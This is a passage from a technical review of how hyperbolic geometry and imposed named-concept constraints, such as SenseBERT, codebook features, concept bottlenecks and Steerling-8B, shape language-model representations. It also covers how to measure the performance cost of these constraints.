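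Yang and colleagues also measured how treelike the distances within a prompt are. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. On a tree, the two largest sums are equal, so the score is based on the gap between them. It is 0 for a perfect tree and close to 1 for a sphere, and four language models scored between 0.06 and 0.12. However, points that are all equally far apart also score 0, and random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly equidistant. By a rough calculation, a hundred random vectors with as many entries as Llama 3 8B's would score about 0.1 or less. A low score is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only if it is clearly below the score of random vectors.

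Several papers from 2026 report gains from hyperbolic components. *Fisher-Rao Geodesic Attention* (2026) has the best-replicated result, from small transformers trained on artificial formal languages. Hyperbolic attention beat flat attention in all 20 paired runs, by 2.1 points on average. In three runs of a 19-million-parameter model, the gap was 4.7 points. This is good evidence that changing the geometry of attention can help on such languages, though the result may not hold for natural language.

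In *HypRAG* (2026), a text encoder that combines hyperbolic and flat parts scored 59.89 on MTEB, a broad benchmark for text embeddings. A flat equivalent and a fully hyperbolic version both scored lower. *HyPASE* (2026) fine-tuned an audio-language model to recognize emotions in speech and scored 68.97, compared with 65.34 for a flat version. But the flat version also lacked one of the training losses, so the 3.6-point difference reflects both geometry and supervision.

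### An audit of vision-language models

Claims about hyperbolic hierarchy are easiest to check in vision-language models, which place images and captions in one space. MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP are hyperbolic versions of CLIP. An ordinary flat network produces a vector, which the exponential map then moves into hyperbolic space. One loss pulls matching images and captions together. Another pushes each image into its caption's entailment cone, because a caption leaves out detail and is therefore more general than the image. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP also learn from image regions and the phrases that describe them.

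In July 2026, Kim and colleagues published an audit of seven released models from these families, along with versions they trained themselves on 13.1 million image-text pairs. They began by asking how curved the occupied part of the space is. The curvature $-c$ doesn't settle this alone, since it also matters how far from the center the vectors lie. If $\rho$ is the length of $x_s$, the relevant quantity is $u = \sqrt{c}\,\rho$, and the exponential map stretches distances across the radius by a factor of

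$$H(u) = \frac{u}{\operatorname{asinh}(u)}.$$

The fully trained models in the audit hardly use the property that makes hyperbolic space treelike. The largest value of $u$ in any of them was 0.37, which corresponds to a distortion of 2.2 percent. A distortion of 10 percent requires $u = 0.84$. The points at radius 0.9 in the Poincaré example have $u = 9.5$, and distances there stretch by a factor of 3.2. At $u = 0.37$, the shortest path between two points at right angles is 71.5 percent as long as the detour through the center, compared with 70.7 percent in flat space.

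The models' code prevents $c$ from falling below 0.1, and the released models have values at or near that limit. When Kim and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.001, $c$ fell to 0.009 in the base-size HyCoCLIP, but the model's vectors became three times as long, so $u$ barely changed (from 0.202 to 0.195).

A nearly flat space could still contain a hierarchy, for instance if general concepts had shorter vectors. The audit therefore separates three signals that hierarchy scores often mix: similarity measured by angle, generality measured by vector length, and an order specific to true parent-child pairs. The tests use the 100 classes and 20 broader superclasses of the CIFAR-100 image dataset.

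| Signal | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | Correlate the cosine distance between classes with their distance in WordNet | 0.46 to 0.49 for released base-size models, 0.37 for flat CLIP |
| Length | Add the difference in vector length to a prediction of WordNet distance from angle | Explains at most 0.3 percent more of the variance |
| Directed pairs | Check whether a class has a longer vector than its own superclass, compared with randomly re-paired superclasses | No released model detectably above random |

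The random pairing matters because specific names might have longer vectors in general, perhaps because their prompts are longer. "Dog" would then have a longer vector than both its true superclass and an unrelated one, such as a superclass of vehicles. The test would detect an excess of 13.5 percentage points 80 percent of the time, so it could miss a weaker order.

Kim and colleagues did find some weak signals. In MERU, vector length was weakly related to generality within branches. In all three families, captions of whole images tended to have longer vectors than captions of their regions, as the theory predicts, but length added almost no information beyond the angle. When they moved from a concept toward the center and looked up the nearest WordNet concepts, they found some order if they searched only the concept's own ancestors, but no model gave a usable order when they searched the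 whole hierarchy.

The entailment cones looked successful but excluded very little. A cone's half-angle is

$$\omega = \arcsin\left(\min\left\{1, \frac{0.2}{u}\right\}\right).$$

At $u = 0.4$ this angle is 30 degrees. At 0.2 or below it reaches its maximum of 90 degrees, and the cone covers half of all directions from its tip. The caption cones in all three families were at or near this maximum, so HyCoCLIP's violation rate of at most 0.4 percent is weak evidence of a learned order. True pairs satisfied most cones far more often than shuffled pairs, but angular similarity could also produce that difference.

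The training loss helps explain the wide cones. Lowering the curvature reduces $u$ and widens every cone, which reduces the penalty even if the model learns no order. In six training runs, the entailment loss pushed the curvature down at every step until it reached its lower limit. Removing this loss delayed the drop in curvature by about 2,600 to 2,800 steps but did not prevent it, so other parts of training also contribute.

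Four months later, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) tested the role of curvature more directly in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*. They trained the same three designs and a fourth, ARGENT, in two sizes each on about three million image-text pairs. Removing the exponential map from the trained models changed average classification accuracy by at most 0.09 points and average retrieval scores by at most 0.23. They then trained flat versions from scratch with the same losses, and these did better in six of eight comparisons on classification and seven of eight on retrieval. On measures that score errors by distance in WordNet, the flat versions did better in 30 comparisons, worse in 9 and the same in 1. The results show that these models can do without curvature, but not that flat space is better, because the differences were small and each model had only one training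 run.

The flat versions also placed images and captions at much the same distances from the center as the hyperbolic ones did, so the losses can produce that arrangement without curved space. The audit by Kim and colleagues gives similar evidence. On searches for broad categories, the base-size HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP reached an average precision of 0.33 to 0.34, while hyperbolic MERU and flat CLIP both reached 0.18 to 0.19. The gain was associated with training on image regions rather than with curvature, although the models also differ in other ways.

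These results apply to networks that are flat until their last step. HELM and hyperbolic attention use curvature inside the network, where it could have a larger effect. Measuring $u$ at every layer and retraining the same architecture with almost no curvature would show whether the effect is larger.

### Curvature does not define classes

Curved space encourages a tree-like arrangement, but it doesn't define named classes. The distance formula doesn't mark where birds end and insects begin, and a bee can still lie closer to the point for "bird" than a penguin does. The choice of root is also a convention, because a rigid motion of hyperbolic space can move any point to the center without changing any distances, just as a tree of organisms can be redrawn with dog at the top. The center represents general concepts only if something in training puts them there, such as a loss on labeled parent-child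 pairs.

*The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) places concepts in the flat spacetime of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. Time gives this geometry a built-in direction. A child concept has to lie in its parent's future, so the time between them must be greater than the distance between them in space. If mammal is at time 0 and dog is 0.5 away in space, dog needs a time later than 0.5. The relation runs one way, and it also holds between a concept and its grandchildren, because the times of the two steps add up, while the direct distance is never longer than the two steps together.

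The method gives WordNet nouns random positions in space and starts them all at time 0. Whenever a child is too early to have its parent in its past, the method moves the child to a time just late enough. Unrelated concepts can also end up in the past of a noun such as dog. The method therefore chooses the concept in dog's past with the smallest value of $T^2 - D^2$ as dog's parent, where $T$ is the time between the two and $D$ is the distance in space. This gives about 90 percent of nouns the right chain of ancestors, and a repair step moves the misplaced children until every chain is right.

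Anabalón and colleagues kept only one chain per noun, and their final embedding reproduced the chains of 82,115 nouns without error. A separate embedding of 1,182 nouns under "mammal" also had no errors, and it included ten concepts with two routes to the root. They quote a mean average precision of 0.927 for five-dimensional Poincaré embeddings on that part of WordNet.

A perfect score means less here than it would on withheld links, because the method checks its output against the taxonomy it was given and corrects every mistake. A plain list of each noun's parent would also score perfectly. Anabalón and colleagues suggest that such embeddings could give language models concept spaces aligned with human taxonomies, but their experiments don't use text or a language model. The experiments also withhold no concepts, so they don't test whether the method could place a new word correctly.

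## Imposing discrete categories and measuring the cost

Curved space can make a model's representations more treelike, but it doesn't divide them into classes. A more direct approach is to specify the classes and train the model to follow them. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters suggest that a language model can learn to predict named classes with little measurable loss in performance. Making it pass all its information through those classes reduces performance more, so the largest model of this kind lets some information bypass them. None of the models described here had to obey a strict taxonomy, so we can't infer from them how one would affect the performance of a large current model.

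Much depends on where the constraint acts. It can be an additional training loss, a bottleneck inside the model, a tree in the output layer, or a set of taxonomic facts for fine-tuning. (*From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, maps a wider range of such designs but doesn't judge which is best.)

### An extra loss for predicting classes

BERT learned by predicting masked words in ordinary sentences. *SenseBERT* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) is a version trained to also predict the masked word's supersense. Supersenses are the 45 broad classes WordNet uses to group all word senses, such as animal, food and artifact for nouns. They form a flat list rather than a taxonomy, so "sparrow" and "mammal" both belong to the animal class.

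WordNet gives all the classes a word can have, but not which one applies in a particular sentence. "Bass" can be an animal, a food, an instrument or a singer. The loss therefore accepts any class in the word's allowed set $A(w)$:

$$\mathcal L = -\log \sum_{s\in A(w)} p(s\mid \text{context}) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A(w)|}\sum_{s\in A(w)} \log p(s\mid\text{context}).$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the allowed classes a high total probability. The second spreads that probability among them, so that the model doesn't settle on one too early. The right class can still get the highest probability because different words appear in the same context. Levine and colleagues give the example of "This bass is delicious", "This chocolate is delicious" and "This pickle is delicious", which become identical once the noun is masked. If each noun has two allowed classes, food and one that the others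 don't share, the loss is lowest when the model gives food a probability of 68 percent and each of the other three classes about 11 percent. Even a perfect learner would therefore end up with a graded answer.

The extra loss made supersenses easier to identify from the model's vectors. A linear classifier on the unchanged vectors scored 75.6, against 65.1 for ordinary BERT. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the model averaged 77.9, against 77.5 for a BERT that the team trained on the same data. Average performance therefore didn't suffer, but scores fell on at least four of the eight listed tasks, including a drop of about two points on sentence similarity. Without a 4.5-point gain on judging grammaticality, the model's average would have been below BERT's.

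SenseBERT can also predict the right class without using it to choose the word. It makes both predictions from the same final state, with a separate set of output weights for each.

### Forcing information through discrete codes

A bottleneck is stricter, because later computation has to work with whatever passes through it. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuned language models with a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. Whenever part of the network produces a vector $a$, the model replaces it with the sum of the $k$ codes that have the highest cosine with $a$. Training minimizes

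$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\lVert C(a) - a\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token and $C(a)$ is the sum of the chosen codes. The second term, an average over the entries of the vector, adjusts the codes to stay close to the vectors they replace.

The codes have no names and none contains another, so the experiment measures only the effect of making representations discrete. In a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, limiting each attention head to eight codes at a time raised the text-prediction loss from 2.41 to 2.74. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 11.1 to 15.5. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so the constraint canceled the benefit of having two and a half times as many parameters.

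With 64 codes instead of eight, the loss was only 2.55. In a one-layer model of children's stories, using 100 codes in the feed-forward part did not reduce performance. But the more codes the model can add together, the less their sum resembles membership in a definite class. The codebooks also covered only the attention heads or only the feed-forward parts of each language model, so information could bypass them through the other parts, which still passed on continuous vectors.

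### Named concepts as a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, each unit of a layer stands for a named concept, and the model computes its predictions from these units. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built one to classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews. ChatGPT proposed 208 to 476 concepts for each of four tasks. Training first makes the units match scores for how relevant each concept is to a text, then fits a sparse linear layer that predicts the category from the units.

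Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's on all four tasks, but only after Sun and colleagues corrected the concept scores used for training. They set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed that concept for an answer other than the text's true one. For example, if ChatGPT proposed "slow service" for negative reviews, the concept scores zero in a positive review that mentions slow service. The training targets therefore contain the answer, and the units may have learned the answer rather than the concepts. Without the correction, accuracy was 0.9 to 5.0 points below the ordinary model's. Sun and colleagues report that a text-generating version also matches standard models.

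Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, trained models of up to three billion parameters on protein sequences, with 718 named concepts. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}.$$

The second term of the loss penalizes wrong concept values. The third keeps the named concepts at right angles to a separate, unnamed part of the representation that also feeds into the prediction. At 150 million parameters, perplexity on antibodies was 3.20 for the bottleneck model and 2.97 for an ordinary protein model. At 24 million parameters, it was 4.29 for the bottleneck model and 8.20 for the ordinary one. That gap is so large that the two smaller models probably differed in more than the bottleneck. Some of the concepts come from real taxonomies,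 such as groups of organisms, but the loss treats all 718 concepts as a flat list.

The largest test on ordinary text is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest public language model designed to be interpretable. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 rather than predicting one token at a time.

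Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, ranging from broad topics such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. A separate model labeled the training text with them, in chunks of about 150 tokens. Before the output layer, Steerling-8B splits its state $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is its vector. The second part, $\hat u$, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts without names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. Training minimizes

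$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}.$$

The concept term compares the named activations with the labels. The reconstruction term trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss. The independence term penalizes linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

The developers filed the concepts under about 2,600 headings of the Library of Congress Classification, which arranges books by subject. But the loss doesn't use this hierarchy. Each named concept is a separate yes-or-no prediction, so "ranked-choice ballot counting" can be fully active while "politics" is inactive. Enforcing the hierarchy would require another loss term, such as a penalty of $\max(0, k_{\text{child}} - k_{\text{parent}})$ for every parent-child pair.

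### How strict is Steerling's bottleneck?

The residual $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, so $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ always add up to $h$, the state an ordinary model would have used. The bottleneck therefore removes no information. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, the developers randomly dropped part of it during training.

Without the residual, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a text-prediction loss well above that of the same design with one. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from about 36 to 31 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. This is the most direct evidence of how much the bottleneck reduces performance. It probably understates the reduction from using named concepts alone, because the unnamed ones were still available.

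The developers report a concept contribution of 0.851 after pretraining and 0.876 after another 150 billion tokens of training, but these figures cover both named and unnamed concepts. The measure also adds absolute values, so opposing effects both count. If the named part raises a word's score by 5, the unnamed part lowers it by 5 and the residual raises it by 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, although the residual accounts for the entire net effect.

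The concept loss of 0.002 is also hard to interpret. Almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk, so a model can get a low average loss by predicting absence. On held-out text, the labeling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a predictor that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023.

Interventions give better evidence of use. When the developers pushed an early version toward a chosen concept, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the push. Training on examples of such pushes helped. The later version scored 1.148 out of 2 on a combined measure of expressing the concept and writing fluently, about the same as the 1.156 the early version scored when the prompt simply described the concept.

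### What Steerling's comparisons say about cost

The developers trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using both the diffusion design and ordinary next-token prediction. As compute $C$ increased, the best loss of the next-token models fell in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$ without concepts and $C^{-0.070}$ with them. For the diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. The developers conclude that the module shifts the scaling curves slightly but doesn't impose a performance penalty that grows with compute.

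The trend is encouraging, but it arises because the list of concepts is the same size in every model. The module therefore makes up 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept models at a large disadvantage that shrinks as the models grow, which makes their curve steeper. The curves don't show that the performance penalty reaches zero.

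Steerling-8B has no matched baseline, because its developers did not train an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model on the same data. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 they had extrapolated from the smaller concept models. They compared it with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, and the others averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, describes its performance as within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That description is fair, and the model is usable, but differences in data and training could hide a sizable drop in performance from imposing the concepts.

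| Model | Parameters | Classes | Comparison | Result with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseBERT | About 133M | 45 named, flat | BERT, same data | GLUE 77.9 against 77.5 |
| Codebook model, eight codes | 410M | Learned codes, no names or hierarchy | Same model fine-tuned without codes | Text loss 2.74 against 2.41 |
| Text-classification bottleneck | About 125M | 208 to 476 named, flat | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Accuracy 0.6 points lower to 0.3 higher |
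| Protein bottleneck | 150M | 718 named, flat | Ordinary protein model | Perplexity 3.20 against 2.97 |
| Steerling design, no residual | 1.5B | 33,732 named, no hierarchy in the loss, plus unnamed | Same design with residual | HellaSwag about 31 against 36 percent |
| Steerling-8B | 8B | Same concepts | Outside models only | Cost not isolated |

### A tree in the output layer

The output layer of a language model normally compares all the words in the vocabulary at once. A tree-structured output layer makes a series of choices instead:

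$$P(\text{dog}\mid x) = P(\text{animal}\mid x)\,P(\text{mammal}\mid \text{animal},x)\,P(\text{dog}\mid \text{mammal},x).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, "dog" gets a probability of 0.04. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms along the path, here 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.92 = 3.22. The total probability of all animal words is always at least that of "dog", so this method builds in a definite order of inclusion. Frederic Morin and Yoshua Bengio used WordNet to help build such a tree in 2005. They wanted speed, and their model was much faster than a standard neural network but predicted text somewhat less well.

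However, the tree organizes predictions of the next word, which can differ from what the text is about. $P(\text{animal}\mid x)$ is the probability that the next word is an animal word, so it should be low after "the dog fetched the", even though the sentence is about an animal. The tree also doesn't guarantee a taxonomy in the earlier layers, because one can add up the probabilities from an ordinary output layer and rewrite them as the same series of choices.

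### Fine-tuning on taxonomic facts

The least invasive method leaves the architecture alone and trains the model on sentences such as "a dog is a kind of mammal". To protect general performance, developers can mix in ordinary text:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}.$$

Both terms are next-token losses. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to its previous behavior but weakens the pressure to learn the facts.

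Powell and colleagues' experiments showed that fine-tuning changes the category a model names more easily than the properties it infers. Sobotka and colleagues' invented taxonomy faded soon after ordinary training resumed. Fine-tuning may therefore leave benchmark scores intact partly because it changes the model so little.

### How to test for harm

The two models should have the same training data, compute and schedule, and about the same number of parameters. Seemingly minor choices can affect performance more than the constraint does. When Steerling's developers continued training for 10 billion tokens, the model scored 41.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one masking schedule and 28.0 percent with another. If a concept module lowered the score by two points, the effect would be impossible to detect next to a difference that large.

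Even a well-matched comparison needs an uncertainty range. Suppose an ordinary model and a constrained one answer the same 10,000 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 600 of these (6 percent). If the ordinary model wins 315 of the 600 and the constrained one wins 285, the constrained model scores 0.3 points lower. The 95 percent margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{10{,}000}} = 0.0048,$$

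or 0.48 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 0.78 points to a gain of 0.18. A tester who had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of at most 0.5 points could not claim that the constraint does no harm. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 230,000 questions.

Many benchmarks are much smaller. In one test by Steerling's developers, adding the training on concept pushes lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics questions, from 43.1 to 41.5 percent. They describe performance as mostly unchanged. If one model was right and the other wrong on 20 percent of the questions, the margin of error would be 2.4 points, so the drop could be noise or a real loss of up to four points.

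This margin accounts only for the choice of questions. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed also get different scores. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points, three runs of each model give a margin of about 0.9 points for the difference between their averages, however many questions there are. Ten runs of each reduce it to 0.4. Few developers can afford to train eight-billion-parameter models that many times, but they can repeat the training of smaller models and check whether the drop in score grows or shrinks with model size.

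Text-prediction loss is usually more sensitive than benchmarks because every token contributes, and a difference in loss can be converted into compute. For the ordinary next-token models that Steerling's developers trained, offsetting a 1 percent higher loss would take about 18 percent more compute. However, both models' losses have to be measured the same way. For one set of diffusion models, four ways of estimating the loss gave limits between 1.9 and 3.4 under unlimited training.

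A small drop in prediction accuracy can hide a serious failure. In one of Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to produce sequences of states in which only certain moves were legal. With the most restrictive codebook, next-token accuracy fell from 46.4 to 45.3 percent, while the share of legal moves in its generated sequences fell from 97 to 64 percent. Evaluations therefore need to measure both prediction accuracy and the validity of what the network generates, and to test other abilities that the constraint is likely to damage.

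Training with a shuffled taxonomy tests whether a gain comes from the meaning of the classes. The tester keeps the shape of the tree and the sizes of its classes, assigns the words to classes at random, and trains another model in the same way. If the real taxonomy does no better than the shuffled one, any gain comes from the extra parameters or the extra training task. For SenseBERT, this test would show whether the small GLUE advantage depends on the meaning of classes such as animals and food.

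The last check is whether the model can bypass the constraint. In a design like Steerling's, the tester can remove the residual and the unnamed concepts at inference, then measure how much performance depends on the named ones. Replacing "animal" with "plant" in the bottleneck should also change later answers accordingly. If a model passes every benchmark but fails these checks, the results show only that adding a taxonomy the model doesn't use does little harm to performance.

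### Where the categories themselves fail

Some of the harm comes from categories that don't fit language. After "she ate a hot", a model has to give "dog" a high probability. If "dog" has a single place in an output tree, under mammal, the model must first predict an animal word in a sentence about food. Giving each sense its own place solves this, but then either the training text needs sense labels, or the loss has to add up the probabilities of all the senses without choosing one, as SenseBERT's does.

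SenseBERT also had to leave many words without class labels in training. WordNet has no entry for "he" as a pronoun, only for unrelated meanings such as helium, so SenseBERT gave common function words no class. It also excluded words of up to three letters, including "dog", "cat" and "bee", because words this short are often abbreviations.

Concepts with several parents cause a different problem. SenseBERT's class probabilities add up to 1, so if the classes included both fruit and food, "apple" could not have a probability close to 1 for each. Separate yes-or-no units like Steerling's allow both, but they also allow the "dog" unit to be on while the "animal" unit is off. Penalizing child concepts for being more active than their parents would permit two parents and still enforce inclusion, if the taxonomy's links are right.

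Membership can also depend on context. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, and a fixed table of words and classes has to list both or choose one. Steerling's labels can vary from one chunk to the next, but they don't identify the word that the concept applies to. The training loss uses the probability that the concept is active on at least one masked token:

$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1-k_t).$$

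Activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on three tokens give 0.64, and reordering them would not change the loss. The labels are also noisy. A language model rated their relevance to held-out chunks at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

No list of named classes covers everything a model needs to predict text. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model's unsupervised concepts include British spelling, typographical errors and the word "you" in six languages. A strict bottleneck without such concepts would have to discard this information or encode it in the activations of unrelated ones. An open channel for unnamed information avoids that, but it can carry a second copy of the named classes. Steerling's independence loss penalizes only linear correlation, so a nonlinear copy could remain. A tester can look for one by training a nonlinear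 probe to recover the named classes from the open channel alone.
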